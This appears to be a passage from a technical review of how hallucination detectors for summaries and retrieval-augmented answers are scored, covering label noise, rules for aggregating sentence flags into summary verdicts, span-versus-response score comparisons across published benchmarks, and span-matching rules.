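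Chen and colleagues tested this on TRIVIA+ by scoring the same detectors against clean labels and deliberately damaged ones. Two damaged sets each changed 15% of the labels, one by using the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the final label and the other by flipping labels at random. A third set came from a language-model judge that matched the human labels about 75% of the time. The table gives F1 scores.

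| Detector | Clean labels | Dissenting annotators | Random flips | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.694 | 0.680 | 0.609 | not tested |
| Judge with examples | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.613 | 0.929 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.611 | 0.763 |
| Judge with optimised prompt | 0.670 | 0.664 | 0.607 | 0.912 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.664 | 0.620 | 0.708 |

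Votes from dissenting annotators barely changed the scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that people disagree mostly on hard examples, where detectors already make mistakes in both directions. Randomly flipping labels also affected easy examples, and it lowered every score. The flips moved the fine-tuned model from last place to first, but only 0.031 separated the five detectors to begin with, so this is weak evidence about detectors whose scores are further apart.

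Language-model labels distorted the comparison most. The judge with examples led the fine-tuned model by 0.029 on clean labels and by 0.221 on language-model labels. Its score on the language-model labels largely measured its agreement with a similar judge. The order of the four detectors hardly changed, but anyone choosing between them would have badly overestimated the difference.

Noise in the training labels had a smaller effect. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of noise. The results don't support the claim in Chen and colleagues' introduction that noise concentrated on particular examples hinders detection significantly, in contrast to random noise. Random flips gave the lowest score, and their discussion of the experiment reports no significant difference. The drop in F1 may understate the damage, because they chose the model's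 threshold on the test data.

Rankings of detectors are fairly reliable when the gaps between scores are large and the label mistakes are unrelated to the detectors. They are much less reliable when a detector was trained on labels from the same annotators, or when a similar model helped to write the labels. Even a correct ranking doesn't give a developer the precision figure needed to decide whether to block outputs automatically. To estimate that figure, people can recheck a random sample of the detector's apparent false alarms and apparent hits, using the definition of an error that matters for the product.

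## From flagged spans to a verdict on the whole summary

A developer who wants to block bad summaries needs one verdict per summary, but most detectors score sentences, claims or words. An aggregation rule turns those scores into a verdict. Two detectors with identical span-level scores can have very different summary-level scores, depending on the rule, the length of the summaries and where the mistakes fall.

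### Aggregation rules

The table applies six rules to the error scores of the Eastmere summary (0.05, 0.10, 0.75, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.45). Rules that need flags use a threshold of 0.6.

| Rule | Calculation | Eastmere result |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | whether at least one sentence has a flag | yes |
| Count | number of flagged sentences | 2 |
| Share | flagged sentences divided by all sentences | 33% |
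| Mean | average error score | 0.40 |
| Maximum | highest error score | 0.85 |
| Product | 1 minus the product of the support scores | 0.99 |

Flagging a summary when any of its sentences is flagged is the same as applying the threshold to its maximum sentence score, because the maximum passes exactly when at least one sentence does. Papers that score support instead of error take the minimum. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) splits a summary into short factual statements and gives the whole summary the lowest of their support scores.

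Ivanov and colleagues apply the any-flag rule to marked spans in ToolHACE, and Yu and colleagues apply it to claims, so an answer passes only if the source supports every claim in it. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM detector that rates the faithfulness of each sentence in steps of 0.1. A response counts as unfaithful if any sentence scores below 0.1. On RAGTruth's answers to questions, this rule has a precision of 68% and a recall of 77%. If 18% of those answers contain errors, as the results of Chen and colleagues imply, the rule flags about 8% of the clean ones. For a six-sentence answer, that corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.4% per sentence, which may be why IBM's cut-off is so low.

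Rules based on the count or share of flags allow a summary to have some flags. Niu and colleagues use a count when they choose whichever of two drafts has fewer flagged spans. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) includes a simple baseline that uses a share. It scores a summary by the fraction of its nouns, numbers, adjectives and pronouns that also appear in the source.

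Question-answering metrics use the mean, which dilutes a single error. If nine sentences have support scores of 0.985 and a tenth has 0.04, the mean is 0.89. A correct summary that rewords its source and scores 0.85 on every sentence would rank lower. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) give a real example from RAGTruth, a response containing the unsupported statement that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. It ranked as more suspect than 99.9% of the other responses when they scored each one by its least confident pair of neighbouring words, but more suspect than only 39.5% when they averaged confidence over the whole response.

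The any-flag rule has the opposite weakness, because wrongly flagging one correct unit marks the whole text as wrong. The model that Yang and colleagues use to split summaries sometimes adds statements, such as "The mass is a noun". Without a step to remove these, balanced accuracy fell from 72.6% to 64.7% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries but stayed at about 70% on XSum summaries, which are one sentence long and so offer fewer chances for an added statement.

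Neither rule is always better. Laban and colleagues got a balanced accuracy of 72.1% with the mean of the sentence scores and 68.8% with the minimum, although most of their summaries have three sentences or fewer, which limits how much the rule can matter. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) also tried scoring each response by its best-supported sentence. That gave an F1 of 0.99 when the wrong responses were wrong throughout, but it did poorly on responses that mixed right and wrong sentences. For those, the harmonic mean was best, with an F1 of 0.81, and the minimum was worst, with 0.66. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) offers both the mean and the maximum for combining fact scores into a sentence score.

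Two other rules fall between these extremes. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a geometric mean, which a low score reduces more than it reduces an ordinary mean. For example, nine claims at 0.95 and one at 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.86 and a geometric mean of 0.71. If the evidence against any claim outweighs the evidence for it, the response gets the worst possible score, regardless of the other claims.

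The product rule treats support scores as probabilities and multiplies them to estimate the chance that every claim is right. In an example from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a response with ten claims at 80% each has an 11% chance of being entirely right. This calculation assumes that the claims are right or wrong independently of each other.

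### The any-flag formulas

Suppose a summary has n units, and the detector decides on each one independently. It flags each error with probability r and each correct unit with probability f. A clean summary escapes only if the detector leaves all n units alone, which has probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So

chance of flagging a clean summary = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A summary with k errors escapes only if the detector misses all k errors and also raises no false alarm on the other n − k units:

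chance of flagging a summary with k errors = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose there are 100 summaries of 20 units each. Twenty summaries contain two errors each, and the other 80 contain none. The detector has r = 0.5 and f = 0.02.

Of the 2,000 units, 40 are errors and 1,960 are correct. The detector finds 20 of the errors and raises about 39 false alarms, so span-level precision is 20/59, or 34%. Recall is 50% and F1 is 0.40.

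The chance of flagging a clean summary is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, which gives about 26.6 false alarms. The chance of flagging a summary with two errors is 1 − 0.5² × 0.98¹⁸, or 83%, which gives about 16.5 correct flags. Summary-level precision is therefore 38%, recall is 83% and F1 is 0.52.

Precision hardly changes because two large effects nearly cancel. The odds that an item is an error rise from 1 to 49 for units to 1 to 4 for summaries, a factor of about 12, while the ratio of recall to false positive rate falls from 25 to 2.5, a factor of 10. The higher F1 on summaries is also less impressive than it looks, because the F1 from flagging everything rises too, from 0.04 on units to 0.33 on summaries.

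The rule can matter more than either change. If the developer requires two flags per summary instead of one, with the same flagged units, the detector flags only 6% of the clean summaries and 41% of those with errors. Precision rises from 38% to 63%, while F1 slips from 0.52 to 0.50. But if each bad summary had only one error, the two-flag rule would cut recall from 66% to 19%. Single errors are common. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers, 78% of the wrong answers contain just one marked error.

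### Longer summaries and other base rates

The next table keeps r = 0.5, f = 0.02 and two errors in each bad summary, but varies summary length and the share of bad summaries.

| Units per summary | Summaries with errors | Span precision | Span F1 | Clean summaries flagged | Summary precision | Summary F1 | Summary F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 0.58 | 10% | 67% | 0.71 | 0.33 |
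| 20 | 20% | 34% | 0.40 | 33% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 20% | 9% | 0.15 | 87% | 22% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 0.18 | 33% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 50% | 57% | 0.53 | 33% | 71% | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 80% | 68% | 0.58 | 33% | 91% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

At 100 units, the detector flags most clean summaries and is barely better than flagging every summary. When 80% of the summaries have errors, its F1 of 0.87 is high but slightly lower than the F1 from flagging them all.

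Real texts differ this much in length. Huang and Lane report averages of about 21 words for one set of summaries, 124 for RAGTruth's summaries and 278 for answers in another dataset. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per word, the any-flag rule would flag 2% of clean 21-word texts, 12% of clean 124-word texts and 24% of clean 278-word texts. To flag no more than 5% of clean summaries, a detector needs a false positive rate of at most 0.26% per unit for summaries with 20 units and 0.05% for those with 100.

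Qiao and colleagues measured the effect on correct answers to questions. They scored each answer by its least confident word and set the threshold to catch 80% of wrong answers. The detector flagged 25% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 77% in the longest. When they averaged confidence over the whole answer instead, the figures were 57% and 54%, so length hardly mattered, but false alarms were common at every length.

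*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared false alarms before and after shortening a set of correct answers. A language-model judge wrongly flagged 52.9% of the original answers, which had a mean length of 48 words, and 23.2% after the researchers cut them to their core, with a mean length of 16 words. Treating each word as an independent chance of a false alarm predicts 21.5% for the shorter answers. The close match is partly luck, since the researchers removed elaboration rather than random words, and elaboration may be harder to check. Four answers also went from unflagged to flagged, which can't happen if the verdict on each word stays the same when other words are removed.

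### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the worked example, the detector misses both errors in five of the 20 bad summaries. In each of those five, it has a 30% chance of raising a false alarm on at least one of the 18 correct units. So about 1.5 of the 16.5 summaries it correctly marks as bad are marked only because of false alarms. With 100 units per summary, this rises to 4.3 out of 19.3. Summary-level recall counts all of these as successes, but an editor who followed the flags would change correct text and leave the errors in place.

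When bad summaries are longer than clean ones, a detector can reach many more correct verdicts without flagging a real error. Suppose the clean summaries have 10 units and the bad ones have 30, and a detector flags 2% of all units at random. It flags at least one unit in 18% of the clean summaries and 45% of the bad ones. If 20 of 100 summaries are bad, its summary-level precision is 38%, the same as the real detector's in the worked example. Its span-level precision is 3%, the base rate of errors among the units. Of the nine bad summaries it flags, on average fewer than one has a flag on a real error.

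Wrong answers are often longer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of Llama-2-13B's RAGTruth responses that contain an error rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Some of that rise probably comes from mixing tasks, because RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions are longer and more error-prone than its answers and news summaries. A detector that tracks length would still score better on the mixed dataset because of this difference between tasks.

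### One long error and nine short ones

Span-level scores can also be much higher than summary-level scores. Suppose ten summaries each contain one error. One error is a fabricated passage of 400 characters, and the other nine are 10-character slips such as a wrong date. A detector marks the long passage exactly, misses the nine slips and raises no false alarms.

Pooling the characters from all ten summaries gives 490 wrong characters, of which the detector finds 400. Precision is 100%, recall is 82% and F1 is 0.90. At the summary level, it catches one of the ten bad summaries, so recall is 10% and F1 is 0.18. A detector that found the nine slips but missed the passage would have a character-level F1 of 0.31 and a summary-level F1 of 0.95.

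Errors vary widely in length. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, the median error is 6 words long and the mean is 9.6, so a minority of long errors make up much of the wrong text. Qiao and colleagues mention a RAGTruth response in which annotators marked a whole paragraph of instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs as an error. If a score pools characters across all texts, that paragraph counts as much as dozens of wrong numbers. Scoring each text separately and then averaging would remove most of this effect.

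### When mistakes cluster

The any-flag formulas assume that a detector's mistakes are independent, but mistakes tend to cluster. The next table uses the same 100 summaries of 20 units each. Every row has a span-level precision of 34% and F1 of 0.40.

| Where the mistakes fall | Summary precision | Summary recall | Summary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 38% | 83% | 0.52 |
| All false alarms in a random tenth of the summaries | 66% | 77% | 0.71 |
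| Detector finds or misses both errors in a summary together | 33% | 65% | 0.44 |
| All false alarms in summaries that contain errors | 100% | 97% | 0.98 |

The formula overstates the false positive rate when false alarms cluster in the same summaries, because more clean summaries then go unflagged. It also overstates recall when misses cluster, because more summaries with errors go unflagged. In the last row, which is the extreme case, every flagged summary contains an error even though two-thirds of the flagged units are factually correct.

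Word-level false alarms cluster because detectors mark phrases. If GenAudit's mistakes were independent, its false positive rate of 0.09% per word would lead it to flag about 11% of error-free 124-word summaries. If its false alarms came in three-word phrases, it would flag about 4%.

Question-answering metrics are prone to false alarms near real errors because the questions they generate can repeat those errors. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary says someone has collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", but the source mentions only the labels. To check the labels, the metric may generate the question "What has the person been collecting for 15 years?" The source can't answer that, so the correct phrase gets a low score too. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval wrongly flagged 35% of correct phrases when the question had copied an unsupported detail, compared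 with 7% when the question contained no error from the summary. These extra false alarms lower the mean score of a summary that does contain errors, which helps explain how such metrics can judge summaries well while flagging the wrong phrases.

The errors themselves also cluster. The table compares the share of texts with an error against the share expected if the same number of errors were spread at random across the texts. The first three rows use data from Kamoi and colleagues, and the rest use counts from Niu and colleagues.

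| Texts | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 25% | 15% |
| XSum summaries, first dataset | 83% | 71% |
| XSum summaries, second dataset | 56% | 52% |
| RAGTruth answers to questions | 39% | 29% |
| RAGTruth restaurant descriptions | 78% | 69% |
| RAGTruth summaries, CNN and Daily Mail | 32% | 31% |
| RAGTruth summaries, recent news | 27% | 28% |

Some of this clustering comes from pooling different models' answers. GPT-4 made 51 of the marked errors in RAGTruth's answers, while Llama-2-7B made 1,010 in the same number of answers.

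Clustered errors lower the summary-level base rate without changing the span-level one. In the worked example, summary-level F1 would be 0.61 if the 40 errors fell in 40 different summaries, but 0.20 if they fell in four summaries with ten errors each. In the second case, the detector catches practically every bad summary, but there are only four, so its 32 false alarms bring precision down to 11%.

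A developer can avoid the independence assumption by running the detector on summaries that people have found clean and counting how many it flags. If it flags 10% of 300 clean summaries, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points.

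## Experiments that score the same detector at both levels

The way flags are counted allows a detector to score well at one level and badly at the other. Finding out how often this happens with real detectors requires scoring the same detector on the same texts at both levels, as Kamoi and colleagues did for question-answering metrics. Many researchers had assumed that these metrics could locate errors because they check a summary phrase by phrase.

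### Question-answering metrics and exact word matching

The metrics work in five steps:

1. The program picks out the named entities and noun phrases in the summary.
2. For each phrase, a model reads the summary and writes a question that the phrase should answer.
3. A second model answers the question from the summary. If it doesn't return the original phrase, the program discards the question.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the source.
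5. The program scores how similar each of these answers is to the original phrase, and averages the scores to get a score for the summary.

A low similarity in step 5 should mean that the phrase is wrong, so the similarities can also serve as span-level scores. Kamoi and colleagues tested QuestEval and QAFactEval, the two best metrics of this kind at the time, against two simpler detectors. The first, exact matching, flags words such as nouns and numbers that don't appear in the source. The second, DAE, is a trained entailment model that checks each grammatical link between words.

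The test summaries came from two datasets in which people had labelled every token. CLIFF has summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and of XSum articles, while GD21 has only XSum summaries. BART and PEGASUS, two summarization models that predate today's chatbots, generated the summaries. A phrase or summary counted as wrong if it contained any wrong token. Half of each dataset was used to choose the thresholds that gave the best F1, one for phrases and one for summaries.

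On whole summaries, the question-answering metrics clearly beat the simpler detectors on GD21, roughly matched them on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, and did worse on CLIFF's XSum summaries. On individual phrases, exact matching beat both metrics on all three sets. The table gives F1 only for phrases that both metrics scored. This favors the metrics, because the main test counts the phrases they discard as correct, and QAFactEval discards about 30% of phrases.

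| | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN and Daily Mail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an error | 52% | 15% | 71% |
| Phrases with an error | 9.9% | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Exact matching, phrase F1 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE, phrase F1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval, phrase F1 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval, phrase F1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every phrase, F1 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

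The last row is approximate for this subset because it uses the base rates of the full test sets. Even so, QuestEval is barely better than flagging every phrase. DAE had an advantage on XSum because its training data included human labels for other XSum summaries.

Kamoi and colleagues also plotted precision at every threshold and found that the question-answering metrics never reach high precision. The samples are small, with about 36 wrong phrases in the GD21 test set and 44 in the CNN and Daily Mail one. But small samples tend to inflate the highest measured precision, so they can't easily explain why it was low.

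### Why correct phrases look wrong

The main cause that Kamoi and colleagues identify is that errors in the summary get copied into the questions. In the matchbox example, a false "15 years" in the question makes a correct phrase look unsupported. In CLIFF's XSum summaries that contain errors, 99% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one wrong word, as did 48% of QuestEval's, which are shorter. For CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the figures were 45% and 26%, respectively. The resulting false alarms do not reduce a metric's performance at the summary level, because they fall in summaries that already contain errors.

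Errors copied from the summary into the question explain only some of the false flags. On GD21, QAFactEval flagged 71% of correct phrases when the question contained no error from the summary, and QuestEval flagged about 85%. On CLIFF's XSum summaries, QAFactEval flagged 36% of correct phrases when the question had copied a detail missing from the source and 35% when it had copied no error. The thresholds probably contribute to these high rates, because tuning for F1 makes a weak detector flag more phrases.

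Shorter questions copy fewer errors but can be too vague. In one example, a summary correctly places heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in the summary, but the article also reports rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. If the model answers with those counties, the metric flags "Cambridgeshire" as an error.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better questions would help by replacing QAFactEval's questions with 2,186 they wrote themselves for 150 CLIFF summaries. For each phrase, they wrote the shortest question that still had a single answer in the summary, the longest reasonable one, and usually some in between. Questions of each length located errors no better than the automatic ones. Picking the best question for each phrase afterwards did significantly better, but that requires already knowing which phrases are wrong.

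They conclude that stronger models for writing and answering questions won't fix the method, and recommend entailment models instead. A developer could now ask a language model which part of a question the source doesn't support, but the model would then be checking the summary directly, and the question would add little.

### RAGTruth responses and characters

Niu and colleagues published paired results for RAGTruth in 2024. At the span level they counted characters.

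| Detector | Response precision | Response recall | Response F1 | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% | 7.8% | 35.3% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% | 18.4% | 60.9% | 28.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% | 55.6% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| Flagging everything | 35% | 100% | 52% | about 4% | 100% | about 8% |

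The last row isn't in their tables. Published recall figures imply that about 943 of the 2,700 test responses contain an error, and the 4% is the share of wrong words in the same texts. GPT-3.5-turbo's response F1 is only one point above the baseline in that row. LMvLM, in which one model cross-examines another, scored below it, at 49.4%. On restaurant descriptions, GPT-4-turbo had 100% recall and 64.3% precision, exactly the scores it would get by flagging every response.

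GPT-4-turbo's F1 falls by more than half from responses to characters, mostly because wrong characters are rare. The model is no worse at distinguishing wrong text from correct text at the character level. It flagged about 60% of the error-free responses, so its ratio of recall to false positive rate was only 1.6. On characters, the false positive rate was about 11% and the ratio was about 5. Its F1 is 1.2 times the baseline on responses and more than three times the baseline on characters. The fine-tuned model's ratio rises from about 6 on responses to about 30 on characters.

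*SOPO*, a more recent paper, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with character-level F1 as the reward. During training, a larger model comments on its mistakes without revealing the answer. The table compares SOPO with three other ways of training the same model and with the larger version of LettuceDetect. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, and CAPO is a variant meant to correct an imbalance in the rewards.

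| Detector | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 | Response precision | Response recall | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 88.0% | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| CAPO | 62.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% | 83.0% | 84.8% | 83.9% |
| GRPO | 66.4% | 55.1% | 60.2% | 87.9% | 80.5% | 84.0% |
| LettuceDetect | 64.9% | 54.0% | 58.9% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5% | 59.9% | 58.7% | 83.4% | 86.0% | 84.7% |

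The supervised model has the lowest character F1 in the table, but its response F1 is within 0.1 points of the best. It marks more text, which lowers its character-level precision but helps it catch more of the bad responses. Its response F1 is nearly the same as SOPO's, but it wrongly flags about 160 clean responses, compared with about 105 for SOPO.

On news summaries alone, the supervised model ranks last of the four Qwen models by character F1 (52.3%) but first by response F1 (73.6%). Only about 204 of the test summaries contain errors, so the small score differences that produce this reversal could be due to chance.

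Ten repeated runs give steadier comparisons for some of the models. SOPO beat GRPO by 3.9 points at the character level and 1.6 at the response level. It beat a model trained to imitate a larger model's written reasoning by 13.3 and 5.6 points. In both cases, the response-level gap was about 40% of the character-level gap, so a response-level leaderboard would understate how much these detectors differ at finding the wrong text.

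*SOPO* also tested larger general-purpose models, but only on spans. GPT-5 had a precision of 30.7% and a recall of 71.1%, and o3 had 43.8% and 63.2%. Both had a higher character F1 than GPT-4-turbo did in 2024, though the prompts differed. Their true precision may be higher, because RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors that an accurate model would mark.

### Answers written from tool output

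The gap between levels is much wider in ToolHACE, the dataset of answers written from the output of software tools. Ivanov and colleagues report an average F1 at each level. The response-level average covers correct answers and three types of error, so a detector has to both detect an error and identify its type.

| Detector | Span F1 | Response F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.8% | 65.0% |
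| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.3% | 72.0% |
| ModernBERT-base, trained on ToolHACE | 65.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 79.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-UHead, trained on ToolHACE | 31.2% | 91.2% |

The Qwen model trained on RAGTruth scores higher than both prompted judges on responses but more than 20 points lower on spans. Training on ToolHACE itself raises response scores far more consistently than span scores. All nine detectors trained on it and tested in English score between 87% and 95% on responses, but between 25% and 79% on spans.

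The scoring method partly explains this. Ivanov and colleagues calculate span scores only on answers that contain an error whose type the detector named correctly. A false alarm on a correct answer can't lower the span score, and neither can an error that the detector missed or put in the wrong category. A weak detector may therefore be scored mainly on easy cases, while a strong one is scored on nearly all the answers that contain errors. ModernBERT-base and GPT-4o are tied on spans, but ModernBERT-base would probably be well ahead if both were scored on the same answers.

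The paper's discussion of prompting doesn't match its results. Ivanov and colleagues write that adding worked examples to the prompt sharply reduced span scores and left response scores about the same. In their table, GPT-5.4-mini lost 2 points on spans and 9 on responses, and the other two judges changed by less than 3 points at either level.

### Words and sentences

Huang and Lane compare word-level and sentence-level scores in SHAM-Bench. A sentence counts as wrong if it contains any part of a labelled span, and as flagged if the detector marks any part of it. The next table shows F1 averaged over all six tasks, and separately for the Zhou summaries, in which 47% of the words are wrong. FAVA is a Llama-2 model trained on planted errors.

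| Detector | All tasks, words | All tasks, sentences | Zhou summaries, words | Zhou summaries, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth tagger | 0.518 | 0.638 | 0.357 | 0.566 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.498 | 0.691 | 0.514 | 0.885 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.482 | 0.638 | 0.559 | 0.845 |
| FAVA | 0.381 | 0.540 | 0.228 | 0.570 |
| PsiloQA tagger | 0.239 | 0.484 | 0.547 | 0.906 |

Across all tasks, the RAGTruth tagger has the highest word-level score and GPT-5-mini has the highest sentence-level score. Sentence scoring does not penalize a judge that finds the right error but marks too much or too little of it. It also helps detectors that flag too much. In machine translation, the PsiloQA tagger has the lowest word score of the five detectors (0.216) but the third-highest sentence score (0.671), while the RAGTruth tagger drops from third on words to last on sentences.

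Flagging every sentence would probably match the detectors' high sentence scores on the Zhou summaries. About 91% of these summaries contain an error, and they average about 21 words, so most are a single sentence. If all of them were, flagging every sentence would score 0.91. The best detector on these summaries, the PsiloQA tagger, scores 0.906 and flags almost everything.

Similar scores at the two levels can also be uninformative. On RAGTruth's answers to questions, the RAGTruth tagger scores 0.865 on words and 0.869 on sentences. Most of those answers contain no errors, and an error-free answer scores 1 at both levels if the tagger marks nothing in it. This hides most of the difference between word and sentence scores.

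### Sentences and long summaries

Zhong and Litman (2025) report a more favourable result in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, which tested 11 detectors on four collections of long summaries. They ranked the detectors by how well they judged sentences and again by how well they judged whole summaries, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

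| Dataset | Summaries | Correlation, using sentence AUROC | Correlation, using sentence balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongEval | 80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| UniSumEval | 980 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Ramprasad | 200 | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| DiverSumm | 293 | −0.11 | −0.36 |

Only the correlations for LongEval and UniSumEval are statistically significant. Zhong and Litman suggest that the levels agree when a dataset is large enough and its summaries vary in how many errors they contain. Size doesn't explain the results well, since LongEval is the smallest of the four datasets. Rarer errors don't fully explain the disagreement either, because the levels disagree on DiverSumm, where 10% of sentences are wrong, but agree on UniSumEval, where only 7% are.

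Sentence-level and summary-level results agree partly because of how the scores are calculated. For most of the detectors, the summary score is the average of the sentence scores. On every dataset except DiverSumm, the human score is also an average, the share of sentences or clauses that are correct. A detector that judged every sentence correctly would therefore judge every summary correctly. This isn't guaranteed for question-answering metrics, which Zhong and Litman left out, because a summary can deserve its low score even when the phrases that lowered it are correct.

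DiverSumm's official summary score uses a yes-or-no label for whether the summary contains any error. This label doesn't explain the lack of correlation between span-level and summary-level scores, because replacing that score with the published correlations for the share of correct sentences still gives a rank correlation of about −0.08.

Two versions of MiniCheck 7B account for much of the disagreement. The plain model ranks fourth on sentences, with an AUROC of 76.5%, but tenth on summaries, with 61.9%. A version that reweights sentences by their role in the text ranks second on sentences and last on summaries. Leaving out these two detectors raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.33.

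A third version also splits the source document into sections before checking it. Compared with reweighting alone, this raised the sentence AUROC only from 78.6% to 81.6%, but the summary AUROC from 60.8% to 89.7%. One possible reason is that, without the splitting, the model scores every sentence about certain documents too high or too low. Averaging reduces errors that vary from sentence to sentence, but not an error that all the sentences share.

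The weak correlation in Ramprasad may come from its noisy labels, which would make the ranking of detectors less reliable at both levels. The expert annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance (0.17 for legal texts and 0.11 for medical ones, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Even where the rankings agree, many of the individual flags can be wrong. On UniSumEval, FineSurE, a prompted judge, flagged 1,129 sentences, but only 392 were wrong in total. Its precision, calculated from its published recall figures, was about 25%. The agreement also depends on which models wrote the summaries. GPT-4o's summary scores had a correlation of 0.54 with human scores on summaries from older models, but only 0.02 on those from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Of the 11 detectors, only Gemini had a significant correlation on the second group, and it was weak (0.14).

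### When one level predicts the other

The next table puts the comparisons on the same scale by calculating rank correlations from the published averages in three of the other experiments.

| Experiment | Detectors | Levels compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAM-Bench, all tasks | 13 | words and sentences | 0.85 |
| *SOPO*, RAGTruth | 6 | characters and responses | 0.60 |
| ToolHACE, English test | 32 | spans and responses | 0.49 |

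The SHAM-Bench row counts each prompted setup as a separate detector, and the *SOPO* row also includes the smaller version of LettuceDetect. The figures are rough because many of the detectors are variants of one another, and there are so few that moving one in the ranking can noticeably change the result. In Zhong and Litman's tests, six of the 11 detectors use one of two MiniCheck models. Even with 11 independent detectors, a measured correlation of −0.11 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

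Scores at the two levels seem to agree best when the units are close in size. A detector that flags a word also flags the sentence containing it, and a sentence can contain only a few other mistakes. In a long response, the detector has many more chances to be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the labelled error.

Agreement also depends on how much the detectors differ in quality. SHAM-Bench's 13 detectors have word-level scores from 0.24 to 0.52, and the worst are bad at both levels. Developers usually choose between detectors that are much closer in quality. The supervised model and SOPO differ by 4.6 points at the character level and 0.1 points at the response level.

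Model rankings by precision and recall may carry over between the span and summary levels better than rankings by F1. Among the four Qwen models, SOPO and GRPO have the highest precision at both levels, and the supervised model has the highest recall at both. F1 also depends on the base rate. A model that marks too much text loses more F1 when 4% of items are errors than when 35% are.

When a task is easy at the response level, detectors can have similar response scores but very different span scores. Among the nine detectors trained on ToolHACE, ModernBERT-base and the larger Qwen model are less than one point apart on responses and more than 13 points apart on spans.

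## How matching and averaging rules change span scores

In the Eastmere summary, the error in "Repairs will take six months" is the phrase "six months". A detector that marks "will take six months" has found the error, but may get full credit, partial credit or none, depending on the matching rule. Researchers then have to choose how to combine the scores of many texts, and that choice can change a published result even more.

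### Matching rules

Five rules cover most of the range.

- **Exact-span F1** counts a predicted span as correct only if it starts and ends exactly where a labelled span does.
- **Character F1** ignores where spans begin and end, and compares the marked characters with the labelled ones.
- **Character intersection-over-union (IoU)** divides the number of characters in both the prediction and the label by the number in either.
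- **Matching above a cut-off** pairs predicted spans with labelled ones and counts a pair as correct if its IoU is high enough. Ivanov and colleagues use a cut-off of 0.75 for ToolHACE.
- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov propose, counts a predicted span as correct if it lies entirely inside a labelled span. A labelled span counts as found if at least one predicted span lies inside it.

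The table scores five possible predictions against the label "six months".

| Prediction | Exact-span F1 | Character F1 | Character IoU | F1 with 0.75 cut-off | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| six months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| six months. (with the full stop) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 | 0 |
| will take six months | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| months | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |

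For a single text, character F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 and IoU always rank predictions in the same order. Huang and Lane therefore expect the two measures to rank detectors similarly, but averaging scores over several texts can produce different rankings. For example, a detector with an IoU of 1 on one text and 0 on another averages 0.50 on both measures. A detector with an IoU of 0.45 on both texts has a lower mean IoU (0.45) but a higher mean F1 (0.62).

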